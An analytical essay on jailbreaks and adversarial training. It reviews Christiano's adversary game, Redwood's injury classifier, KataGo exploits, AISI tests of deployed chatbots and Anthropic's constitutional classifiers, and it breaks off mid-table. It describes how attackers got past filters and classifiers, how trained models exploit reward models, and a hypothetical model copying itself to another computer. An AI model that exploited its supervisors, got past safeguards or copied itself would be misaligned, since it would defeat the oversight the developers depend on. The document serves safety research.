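Developers want chatbots to refuse dangerous requests however they are worded, and jailbreaks show that training has not achieved this. The failure is worrying because the requirement is modest. "Don't help anyone build a bomb" is much simpler than "do what people would want if they thought about it carefully". A person can often tell from a reply whether the model broke the rule, and developers have both commercial and moral reasons to enforce it. If training can't make a model follow this rule on every input, there is little reason to expect it to do so for a subtler one.

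In March 2023, FAR.AI's researchers wrote in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* that they knew of no machine-learning system that solved a non-trivial problem and had withstood a well-resourced attack. They acknowledged that most ordinary software is also insecure, but noted that its security has improved. Most attackers now cannot break into a major operating system remotely, whereas the researchers found exploiting machine-learning systems "often alarmingly easy".

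The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, makes a broader case in *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*. One of its examples is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. After being told it could make politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made a series of antisemitic remarks. Musk said he had tried and failed to fix Grok's behaviour by changing the system prompt, the instructions placed just before the user's message, and complained that the problems lay deeper in the model. MIRI concludes that developers understand so little about what causes such problems that they can only patch them by trial and error.

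These examples support the premise that a system can behave well on average and still fail badly, but they don't show that the failures are malign. Grok's remarks were vile, but nothing in MIRI's account suggests that Grok was using them to achieve anything.

FAR.AI's researchers accept that an aligned system that attackers can exploit is not necessarily dangerous. They worry more about what they call helper systems, the models that developers use to train or check the main one. A reward model is one such helper. Training pushes the main model towards whatever answers the reward model scores highly, including worthless ones that happen to score well. This can happen without anyone intending an attack, and without the main model knowing that it is exploiting anything.

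The researchers gave subjective estimates of this risk for several approaches to alignment. They rated it high for training on a learned reward and for methods, such as debate, that use AI to help people judge work they can't judge alone. They rated it low to medium for tools that only audit a finished model, because the audit doesn't supply the training signal. An audit still creates some selection pressure if developers abandon every training run that fails it, because they are then selecting for models that pass, whether or not those models are safe.

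This argument connects jailbreaks to malign failures indirectly. A model that is easy to jailbreak may also be a poor judge of another model, and so may reward the wrong goal. A benign failure in the judge can then produce a malign failure in the model it judges.

How often this would happen depends on whether people catch the exploits. If they notice the worthless answers, they can mark them as bad and retrain the reward model, losing only time and labelling effort. The FAR.AI researchers agree that such corrections help, but see a significant risk that the main system will find new exploits faster than people can correct them, or learn to trick the people as well. They gave a 20 per cent chance that someone would solve adversarial robustness before AI transformed society, a 45 per cent chance that this would happen only afterwards, and a 35 per cent chance that nobody ever would. They set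 a fairly low standard for a solution, requiring only that nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe.

### Jailbreaks as a form of control

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject the argument that jailbreaks show a lack of control over AI. Sam Marks, in a comment on Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), quotes their essay as saying that the argument makes no sense "because jailbreaks are themselves an AI control method". Marks wrote that he didn't really understand the point. Another commenter explained that a human has to carry out the jailbreak, so the examples show people keeping control of the model.

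On this view, the developer and the user both steer the chatbot. The developer trains it to refuse, the user finds words that make it comply, and the developer trains it again. The chatbot is too obedient, each time following whoever steered it last. A chatbot with a stubborn goal of its own ought to be hard to persuade, at least when the request conflicts with that goal. The two kinds of failure also need different remedies. A company can deal with misuse by checking who its customers are, screening their messages and banning some of them, but these measures don't change the model's goals.

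A critic of the essay, in *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, answered that people worried about existential risk don't make the argument from jailbreaks. This is too sweeping, since FAR.AI's researchers had cited the weaknesses of language models in a discussion of alignment earlier the same year. But someone can take the risk seriously without treating every jailbreak as a sign of misalignment. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an Anthropic researcher judges most current large language models to be "pretty well aligned", which would make no sense if every model that people can jailbreak counted as misaligned.

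I think Belrose and Pope are right that jailbreaks reveal little about a model's own aims. Their wording is less convincing as a claim about control, because it doesn't specify who has control. A car that any passer-by can drive away is easy to steer, but it isn't under its owner's control. Developers want a model to keep the behaviour they set when other people try to change it.

The reply also assumes that a human will do the steering. In the same discussion, Ryan Greenblatt quoted Belrose and Pope's claim that even superhuman AI will remain much more controllable than humans for the foreseeable future. They expect each generation of controllable AIs to help control the next. Greenblatt thought this would work if each generation could ensure that the next was aligned in a fairly strong sense. He did not think it clearly followed from a weaker kind of control, in which safeguards only stop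 the new AIs from causing a catastrophe while people use their work.

Jailbreaks also matter to this plan because today's models would become helpers in FAR.AI's sense if they supervised tomorrow's. The systems they supervised might be better than any person at finding words that sway them. The obedience that Belrose and Pope find reassuring in a chatbot would then be a weakness in a supervisor. In the discussion, Belrose denied that their arguments depended on future AI resembling a language model, and said they held as long as developers could adjust the AI's internal parameters directly. But developers who rely on a supervisor to decide which adjustments to make will make the wrong ones if it has been swayed.

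### Security failures as early warnings

Jailbreaks may also come from the same source as later alignment failures without being alignment failures themselves. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) recommended working on adversarial examples because they were a concrete AI safety problem that researchers could take up in the short term, and were hard enough to need a serious research effort.

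People who jailbreak chatbots for fun show developers which inputs training didn't cover while most of the consequences are still minor. Ordinary use might not reach those inputs until the model is running something important. Jailbreakers also apply the kind of pressure that a capable AI might later apply to its own supervisors. A developer who can't stop bored teenagers from getting around a safeguard shouldn't rely on it against a system that is smarter than they are.

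The comparison with security is discouraging. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a computer security researcher warned alignment researchers that in ten years they might be where his own field is now if they took a similar path. FAR.AI's researchers found that a decade of intense work on image classifiers had produced only modest gains in robustness.

But Christiano classed security vulnerabilities as benign failures, and he expected malign failures, the kind he feared most, to be rarer and easier to avoid. If he was right, a long record of failing to stop attackers would not imply a similar record of failing to prevent malign behaviour.

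Whether stopping jailbreaks would help prevent malign failures depends on what causes those failures. If ordinary gaps in training make a model that is honest in familiar situations deceptive in some unfamiliar one, attackers are looking for the right kind of gap, and methods that close the gaps they find should help. If the model has instead acquired a goal of its own and behaves well for strategic reasons, developers could stop every jailbreak without changing that goal. They might even make the goal harder to correct, because training a model to hold firm whatever anyone tells it could also make it resist legitimate correction. But a model that accepts correction readily may accept it from the wrong person. Developers want the model to yield only to them, and the planted invoice instruction shows how poorly current models judge who is speaking.

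### What a jailbreak can be evidence for

A successful jailbreak is strong evidence that the model's safety training did not cover that input. It also proves that the model still has the knowledge or skill it displayed, so the training suppressed the help without removing the ability to give it. If the model also judges or screens the work of other AI systems, the jailbreak is some reason to doubt that it can resist a system that has learned to exploit it.

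A jailbreak is poor evidence of how often a model fails or what it would do when nobody is attacking it, because the attacker chose the input to make it fail. A model's refusal of every attacker is also poor evidence of how it would behave otherwise, since it may refuse for good reasons or bad ones.

Christiano's distinction suggests what evidence of malign failure would look like. Suppose ten people, each with a different aim, jailbreak the same model. If each gets roughly what they asked for, the model's behaviour follows the attackers' goals and the failures are benign. But the attackers' goals could not explain the model's behaviour if, in all ten conversations, it also did something none of them had requested, such as trying to copy itself to another computer, and found new ways to do it when the first attempt failed.

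## Adversarial training as the first remedy

Christiano proposed a practical substitute for the exhaustive search in his hardening procedure, using a second learning system as a skilled opponent to look for failures in the first. Researchers have since tried versions of this idea on a story-writing program, Go programs and language models of many sizes.

### A game between agent and adversary

In *Learning with catastrophes*, agent A is the system the developers want to use, and adversary B plays the part of its environment. Suppose A is a robot lawnmower. B decides what appears on the lawn, A decides where to drive and when to run its blades, and they take turns until the episode ends. B wins if the oracle judges the transcript catastrophic, for example because the mower has run over a sleeping cat. Before each real episode, the developers do the following:

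1. Set a counter to zero.
2. Let A and B play one game.
3. If B wins, add the transcript to A's training data with a reward of −1 and to B's with a reward of +1, then return to step 1.
4. If B loses, add the transcript to B's training data with a reward of −1 and raise the counter by one.
5. Return to step 2 until the counter reaches N, a number the developers chose beforehand. Then let the real episode begin.

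Each win for B resets the counter, so the mower reaches a real lawn only after N games in a row without a win for B. B learns from its rewards which situations confuse this particular mower, and it has to find subtler ones as the mower improves. B gains nothing by making a cat appear directly under a spinning blade, because the oracle should not count that as the mower's mistake.

The game takes far less work than an exhaustive search, but N clean games are weaker evidence. If B can beat the mower in one game out of a thousand, it will still lose a thousand games in a row about 37 per cent of the time. Raising N to 3,000 cuts that chance to about 5 per cent. But a larger N only improves the estimate of how the mower does against B. If B never tries hiding the cat under a dust sheet, even a million clean games won't show what the mower does to dust sheets. The safety of the procedure depends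 on Christiano's hope that B would play well enough that if it couldn't produce a catastrophe, "then the real environment can't produce a catastrophic transcript either".

In his companion post, "Red teams", Christiano presented this kind of search as the most realistic route to reliable systems. But in *Learning with catastrophes* he mentioned "serious problems with this approach" and wrote, "I don't think it can work on its own". Developers could combine it with, for example, relaxations or training on disturbances to the model's internal state.

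Christiano was more optimistic about an adversary with plenty of resources. In the online discussion of his research plans, he said that adversarial training would probably work fine if nobody had to keep the overseer's job manageable. He also suggested that once an agent seemed acceptable, developers could freeze it and keep searching for failures much longer. A frozen agent is easier to study because the adversary's discoveries don't go out of date.

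### How quickly the search slows down

In Christiano's 2018 example, in which the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds to find, a year of searching finds 24 failures. Suppose the developers correct all 24, and ordinary use then produces the remaining failures at the rate the search would have found them. The twenty-fifth occurs once every 2^25 seconds, the twenty-sixth once every 2^26 seconds, and so on. Together they produce one failure every 2^24 seconds, or one every 194 days. The owner of a single mower might accept that if the failures were minor. But if customers run a million mowers, one fails about every 17 seconds. Failures would be rarer if correcting one also removed others that the search never found.

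Christiano mentioned two other difficulties in the same post. Adversarial training might take a long time to converge, or it might never converge, with A and B adapting to each other indefinitely. He thought these problems were significantly less likely to be fatal than the failures an adversary misses.

### What researchers on adversarial images already knew

Researchers who studied adversarial images had many reasons for similar doubts. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trace the discovery of adversarial examples in image classifiers to 2014 work by Szegedy and colleagues. Christiano's 2018 post cites "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) as an example of adversarial training. That paper appeared two years before Christiano described his game.

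"Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks" (Uesato et al., 2018) names the game's main weakness in its title. If the attacker is weak, a defence can look good because nobody has tested it properly. Likewise, N clean games against a poor adversary can make a model look more reliable than it is.

DeepMind (2019), writing for a general audience about bugs in learned models, said that machine-learning systems "are not robust by default" and that testing on held-out data reveals only average performance. It described adversarial testing, robust learning and formal verification as ways to find and eliminate the bugs. Christiano's three techniques from 2018 overlap with these methods, so he deserves little separate credit for noticing that good average performance can hide bad failures, or that adversarial training might leave some of them in place.

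Christiano asked for something different from most of the image research. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues point out in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* that most adversarial training work on images concerns small changes to a picture, within a fixed mathematical limit. A slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, so a computer can mark the classifier's answer. Christiano wanted to rule out catastrophic behaviour on any plausible input. That leaves no original picture to compare with, so someone has to judge the result. He worked on this broader problem with five co-authors in the 2018 paper "Unrestricted Adversarial Examples". They included Ian Goodfellow and Nicholas Carlini, both known for their work on adversarial images.

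His caution stands out more among people worried about advanced AI. They often expected the problem to go away by itself, according to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*.

### Redwood's story-writing experiment

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, ran the most direct test of Christiano's proposal, at his suggestion. Ziegler and colleagues built a system to read three sentences of a story and write a next sentence in which nobody is injured. Injury was an arbitrary stand-in for catastrophe. The researchers chose it because people without special training could recognize it and fairly small models could do the task.

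A language model trained on a large archive of fan fiction proposed sentences, and a second model, the classifier, scored each one by how likely it was to introduce an injury. The system drew proposals until the classifier passed one, so the classifier worked like a safeguard classifier on a chat product. It had 304 million parameters, which was small even in 2022.

The researchers first trained the classifier on 166,210 snippets, each made up of three sentences and a continuation. Hired contractors labelled the snippets, about a tenth of which contained new injuries. Three rounds of attack followed, with the researchers retraining the classifier on the results:

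- **Handwritten examples.** Contractors wrote 1,492 snippets that they thought described an injury but that the classifier scored as safe. Other contractors, who checked the labels, agreed about the injury in only 46 per cent of the training examples.
- **Paraphrases.** The language model GPT-3 reworded the handwritten snippets, which produced another 12,514 training examples.
- **Rewrites with a tool.** Contractors edited injurious snippets in an interface that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. This added 4,904 training examples, 62 per cent of them injurious.

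The researchers then measured the average time contractors needed to find a new failure in the original classifier and in the one trained on all three kinds of attack.

| Attackers | Original classifier | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| With the rewriting tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors took, both with the tool and without it. Without the tool, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the trained classifier was wide, from 31 to 67 minutes. The tool made contractors about one and a half times as fast. An earlier version of the paper, by Ziegler and colleagues (2022), had reported a tenfold advantage from an informal experiment.

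The training seemed to correct some general weaknesses. Classifiers from later rounds caught many of the rewrites aimed at earlier ones. Rewrites aimed at the final classifier also fooled its predecessors, which suggests that adversarial training had left some old failures in place but had not created many new ones. A researcher also rated the severity of ten snippets per classifier without knowing which classifier each had fooled, and the injuries in snippets that fooled later classifiers seemed somewhat less severe.

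Performance on ordinary stories barely changed. Of the 2,447 snippets containing injuries in a fresh set of 100,033, each of the four classifiers missed two or three. People found filtered and unfiltered continuations about equally good, although the filter rejected around a quarter of the harmless continuations. These rejections were tolerable because a story can continue in many reasonable ways, whereas a program that has to produce the one correct dose of a medicine can't simply discard an answer and try another.

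This strict filtering, rather than adversarial training, produced nearly all the reliability on ordinary stories. In the earlier version of their paper, Ziegler and colleagues estimate that filtering with the original classifier cut the rate of injurious continuations from about 2.4 per cent to 0.003 per cent. After adversarial training the estimate was 0.002 per cent, but the difference means little because there were so few failures to count.

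The same classifier could therefore fail on about one in 30,000 ordinary continuations, while a contractor with a good tool could make it fail once every 13 minutes. Redwood estimated that finding one failure by labelling random continuations would cost about $10,000, whereas finding one with the tool cost about $8 in contractors' time. A company that tested only with random samples would have greatly overestimated how well its filter would stand up to an attacker.

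Redwood's results also compare unfavourably with Christiano's example, in which the time needed to find the next failure doubles whenever developers remove one. Redwood trained the classifier on more than 6,000 injurious adversarial snippets, and the time doubled once. Some of those snippets were near copies of each other, so they don't represent 6,000 separate kinds of failure. Even so, contractors still found failures in less than half an hour, and a year contains about 20,000 half-hours.

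### Redwood's second assessment

Redwood announced the results in a cheerful tone, which the team soon regretted. That September, Ziegler published a more sober assessment, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022), under his username. The team had aimed for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injurious continuation, and had fallen well short. Random samples still contained failures, and adversarial training had not reduced their frequency.

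After the paper appeared, one of the researchers used the tool for about 40 minutes to construct a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10 per cent chance of being injurious, low enough to pass the strict filter. Most of the contractors' examples had been much less clear, such as an indirect reference to an injury that happened the day before. The contractors had followed their instructions, which rewarded low classifier scores and did not ask for severe injuries. As a result, the classifier had been trained on few examples of the kind of failure that mattered most.

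Ziegler also suspected that the classifier had learned to recognize the contractors' style. Snippets may read oddly when people repeatedly change words to lower a score, and a classifier can learn to flag odd wording without getting better at recognizing injuries. If so, the measured doubling would overstate the improvement. The team had updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the final version of the tool, so contractors could keep reusing the same few tricks. Frequent updates would have forced them to find new ones.

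According to the assessment, the project did not prove that adversarial training fails, because the small classifier had not learned to label the adversarial examples correctly even at the usual cut-off of 50 per cent, rather than the strict threshold. At 50 per cent, it marked more than 99 per cent of the held-out tool-assisted rewrites as safe, although most of them described injuries. A larger model or better training might have done better. Ziegler concluded that people shouldn't expect robustness in difficult settings while making many mistakes, but that the results were little evidence of what a well-run attempt at an easier task might achieve.

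Quintin Pope, commenting on dmz's post, gave GPT-3, a much larger model, the exploding-eyes passage and asked whether it contained violence or injury. GPT-3 did badly without further guidance, but it found the injury when Pope instructed it to go through the passage step by step. A reply pointed out that this was unsurprising, since the researcher had built the passage to fool a different model. A fair comparison would require using the tool to attack GPT-3 and seeing how long it took to find a failure.

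Redwood's choice of task creates a deeper problem for using the result to judge Christiano's argument. When a classifier doesn't understand that a sentence describes an injury, its failure is benign because it comes from incompetence, and Christiano never expected to eliminate such failures. Ziegler recommended tasks in which only a capable model could cause the catastrophe, such as hacking into a data centre and feeding its operators false information. A model that can do this presumably understands what it is doing, so training it not to might be easier than training a classifier to recognize every description of an injury. The experiment doesn't show whether it would be easier.

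### Go programs that stayed beatable

Go looks like a promising setting for adversarial training. The best programs play far better than any human, each turn allows a limited number of moves, and a computer can determine the winner without human help. Robustness also doesn't conflict with the program's purpose, because beating a strange opponent is part of playing Go well.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent program that reliably defeated KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The opponent mostly exploited KataGo's poor handling of groups of stones that form a ring. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy and convincingly beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

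KataGo's developer responded with adversarial training. From December 2022, 0.08 per cent of KataGo's games against itself, and later a few tenths of a per cent, started from handwritten positions involving the weakness. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found that the resulting program never lost to the original opponent. But when they trained that opponent further against the improved program, its win rate rose to 92 per cent. The extra training took only 8 per cent of the computing power used for the defence.

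Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then ran into a rule against repeating an earlier position. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added examples of this and of a newer ring attack to the training. The researchers then trained another adversary, which won 56 per cent of its games against the strongest version from that May, even when KataGo used 65,536 "visits" of search per move. Visits measure how much the program looks ahead, and about 64 are enough for superhuman play.

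They also ran something close to Christiano's game themselves. They started with the original KataGo and the original adversary and went through nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the new KataGo. Eighteen per cent of the defender's training games were against the adversary, a much larger share than KataGo's developer had used. With enough search, each defender quickly learned to win more than 95 per cent of its games against the adversary it had trained on, but new adversaries kept beating the defenders.

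| Defence | Adversary | Visits per move for the defender | Adversary's wins | Adversary's compute, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten positions | One using the two-stone weakness | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Nine rounds of training | The ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of training | A new one from outside the nine rounds | 512 | 81% | Less than 5% |

The last row is the most damaging to Christiano's hope. The defender had beaten all of the first eight adversaries, which is roughly the record his procedure requires before a real episode. An opponent that had taken no part in the rounds then found another version of the same weakness. To a human player, the versions looked much alike, and none was particularly hard to defend against. The program had learned to handle the examples it had seen without learning the general idea that would have covered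 them all.

Some rounds could also have given false reassurance, because the fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did poorly against the defenders they faced. But the ninth adversary beat those defenders too, even when the defenders searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training, and that these defenders were no stronger than the others. In Christiano's terms, B had stopped finding failures because of its own limitations.

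Adversarial training had some effect. When the final defender used a lot of search, attacking it took more computing power than attacking the original KataGo. The ninth adversary's 42 per cent win rate was also well below the 97 per cent that the original opponent achieved against an undefended KataGo, though KataGo used less search in those earlier games. The researchers also replaced KataGo's neural network with one of a different design, but the program still lost to ring attacks. They suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program practises mostly against an opponent with the same blind spots.

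The conditions in these games partly favoured Christiano's argument, because the programs were highly capable and the researchers could generate as many examples as they could pay for. But a Go program cannot avoid failure by staying well away from anything irreversible, as the gardening robot can by staying inside the garden. It has to judge every contested group of stones correctly. The results are therefore better evidence about whether adversarial training can correct general incompetence than about whether it can prevent one easily avoidable kind of action.

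### Model size and Christiano's conjecture

In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano guessed that adversarial training would probably work with a large enough model and enough data. Later research on images has partly supported him. Howe and colleagues summarize this research as showing that networks become more robust when they are made deeper or wider, or are trained on more unlabelled images. But Debenedetti and colleagues (2023) and Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), who studied how robustness grows with computing power, concluded that scale alone was not a full solution.

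Howe and colleagues did a similar study of language models. They used two families of models, ranging from 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters, and focused on tasks with a clear right answer, such as deciding whether an email is spam. They counted an attack as successful only if the model had answered correctly beforehand, so that a small model's ordinary mistakes wouldn't make it look less robust than it was.

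Size alone did not reliably make models harder to attack. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in one family and less than 20 per cent of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model more than 50 times as large as another in the same family was easier to attack. On a task comparing the lengths of two words, size made no apparent difference.

The benefits of size were clearer with adversarial training. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to reach a given level of robustness, and what they learned from one kind of attack often carried over better to another. Christiano's 2^N example leaves out this transfer. However, each example took more compute to process in a larger model, so small models gained more robustness for the same amount of compute.

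Attackers gained from extra computing power too. Howe and colleagues measured how much attackers needed to keep their success rate at 2 per cent as the defender did more adversarial training. In every model they studied, the amount the attacker needed grew more slowly than the amount the defender used, so the attacker gained an advantage when both sides doubled their computing power. If the attacker's amount grew as the square root of the defender's, for instance, a defender who used a hundred times as much would force the attacker to use only ten times as much.

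The attacker's advantage shrank as models got larger. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues well beyond the models they tested, sufficiently large models with adversarial training might eventually take more resources to attack than to defend. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which compared three models with between 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, found less encouraging results for size alone. The larger models took more resources to attack but were not correspondingly harder to jailbreak, and how much size helped depended on the type of attack.

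Larger models do learn more from adversarial training, as Christiano conjectured, but researchers have not found an amount of capacity and data at which the method becomes reliable. Howe and colleagues note that more than a decade of work has failed to produce a dependable defence. Christiano never said how much capacity and data would be enough, so these failures can't refute his conjecture. They do favour Yudkowsky's expectation that the weaknesses would survive any realistic amount of computing power, at least for the amounts tried so far.

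## How far jailbreaks have persisted in deployed models

Redwood's story filter and the Go programs were research projects. Companies that sell chat assistants have more reason and more money to protect their systems, yet their products still have jailbreaks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of tests. AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. These jailbreaks reliably drew out forbidden answers that were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

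In some cases, though, jailbreaks had become much harder to find. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the first, using an already public attack. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. Once found, the two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

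The 40-fold figure comes from one pair of systems and one of the most heavily defended kinds of request. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), a talk about AISI's work, Xander Davies called expert time a "pretty rough metric". A tester may get lucky with one system and not the next, and testers gain experience with each system they break. But luck would have to be extreme to explain a gap between minutes and a full working day, and practice should have made the later system quicker to break.

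### Where the protection is thin

The strength of safeguards varies by type of request and by company. Davies described one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. His team took around 30 minutes to jailbreak some companies' latest models and around five hours for others. AISI found that safeguards were uneven even within a single category of misuse, with some systems answering certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

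This is partly because companies choose where to focus their effort. A developer may build a separate monitoring model for biological weapons and have nothing similar for fraud. Some categories are also easier to defend because few people have an innocent reason to ask about them. Hardly anyone needs help making a pathogen more dangerous, but thousands of programmers ask about software weaknesses every day, and a filter that blocked all those questions would make the product useless for their work.

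Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are particularly hard to protect. AISI reports that basic techniques can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals. Users can also switch off any separate monitoring model, and developers can't fix weaknesses in copies they no longer control. Removing harmful material from the training data may help, since a model can't reveal what it never learned, but AISI says it is unclear how precise and effective this will be.

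These differences help to explain why, as Davies observed, jailbreaking looks very easy on social media and hard in some company papers. Both impressions can be accurate for the same model if one person asks it for toxic jokes and another asks it for a virus.

Davies recalled that people once expected smarter models to understand the situation well enough to stop giving harmful answers. AISI checked this with data from a public competition it ran with the company Gray Swan AI, in which people tried to get models to comply with a range of malicious requests. It compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and found that differences in score accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). More capable models did slightly better on average, but the effect was tiny compared with the 40-fold improvement, which Davies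 attributed to targeted investment by companies.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of capability, because the models also differed in their safety training. So it can't settle Christiano's conjecture that adversarial training would work with a large enough model and enough data. But it is evidence against simply waiting for the problem to disappear. AISI adds that a more capable system may even be easier to attack if its developer doesn't also improve the defences around it.

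### Tests since the end of 2025

The institute's later results follow the same pattern. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. That spring its testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder, it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

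The next model, GPT-5.6, went through several rounds of testing before its launch. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, by the security vendor Penligent, relays OpenAI's statement that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, some within hours. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks with software tools and did not appear to reduce the model's performance on public tests of hacking skill. OpenAI said it had reproduced the specific attacks and put measures in place against them. If each round began after OpenAI had dealt with the previous round's attacks, the testers kept finding new ones, much as new adversaries kept beating KataGo.

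Some company figures show clear progress. OpenAI reports that its newer GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in its own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The security firm 0DIN tested its catalogue of known jailbreaks on three successive Anthropic models. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Claude Fable 5. The last count is a minimum, because 0DIN lost access to Fable 5 before finishing.

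Such tests measure how well a model resists attacks that have already been collected. *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (October 2025), reported that attacks adapted to twelve published defences overcame most of them more than 90 per cent of the time, although the defences' developers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. A low success rate for old attacks is still useful, since many real attackers will only try what they find online, but it is weak evidence about an attacker who studies the new defence first.

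### Classifiers around the model

Much of the recent progress has come from protections added outside the model, including safeguard classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic train these classifiers.

The researchers start with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the list permits explanations of school chemistry and forbids help with obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model without the usual training to refuse then writes example requests and answers for every item on the list. Other programs translate and reword the examples and apply known jailbreaks to them, and another invents new attacks. The training data consists of these examples and a large collection of harmless texts. When a new danger appears, the developers can change the list and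 generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

The 2025 system has two classifiers. One checks the user's input. The other estimates, after each token of the model's reply, how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a fixed threshold, the system cuts the reply off.

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of the system, one of them a prototype. They invited 405 people to attack the prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get it to answer ten forbidden questions. The attackers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. Nobody submitted a report with answers to all ten questions that had even half the detail of an unprotected model's, and nobody got more than six answers that were about as detailed as the unprotected model's. But the prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

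The researchers then trained a less restrictive version and tested it with automated attacks. It refused more than 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts of kinds left out of its training, compared with 14 per cent for the same model without classifiers. It raised the cost of running the model by 23.7 per cent and the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which would mean 38,000 extra refusals a day on a service with ten million daily requests.

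The two results can't be combined because they come from different versions of the system. People spent thousands of hours attacking the version that was too strict to sell, while programs attacked the practical one. Anthropic later said that a bug bounty, in which it paid outsiders to break the system, had turned up one universal jailbreak against this first generation of classifiers.

The prototype could also leak forbidden material even when its classifier made the right decision. One participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to a bug in the surrounding software, which kept sending up to 128 tokens of a reply after the classifier had flagged it.

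By January 2026 the company had a design that needed much less compute. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced the separate checks with a classifier that judges each reply together with the request that led to it. They then split the work into two stages, with a small classifier screening every exchange and passing only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In the final version, the first stage checks the protected model's internal state, which takes very little compute.

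Paid attackers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions from each system. The researchers called a jailbreak high-risk if it got the system to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, separate checks | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
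| Reply judged with its request | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with an internal check | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the final system costs less than a twentieth as much to run as the earlier design. In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it flagged about one real request in 2,000. Companies once had to weigh safety against a noticeably larger computing bill, but expense is no longer much of a reason to go without this protection.

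Attackers spent roughly 1,700 hours on the final system and found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours. No single jailbreak got detailed enough answers to all eight questions. With only one high-risk jailbreak, it is harder to tell how much more robust the final system is. If it had failed as often per attempt as the two-stage system, attackers making 198,000 attempts would still have found at most one high-risk jailbreak nearly half the time.

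That last result needs careful interpretation, because a bounty can attract hundreds of people and still miss jailbreaks that a few better-equipped specialists will find. In the two-stage system's bounty, nobody found a jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight questions in enough detail. But Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert testers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

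Attacks that get past a classifier can also make the model's answers less accurate. Two attacks that evaded the earlier design cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent in one case and 49 per cent in the other. Someone who follows instructions from a model impaired this way may fail at the first difficult step. But developers can't rely on this protection, because Zhu and colleagues found that the more capable Opus 4.6 lost much less of its performance when jailbroken than a small model did.

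### What it costs to break four models

Companies usually describe their safeguards in their own terms and compare a new model with their last one. In July 2026 FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which compared models across companies using the same attacks under the same conditions. It tested four models on requests concerning chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats, and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the 72 requests in any one of these five fields.

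The researchers assembled 1,000 attacks at random from a collection of mostly public techniques. An experienced red-teamer chose another 500 from the same collection. The researchers used the random attacks to estimate how much an attacker with their software would spend, on average, to find one universal jailbreak.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
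|---|---|---|---|
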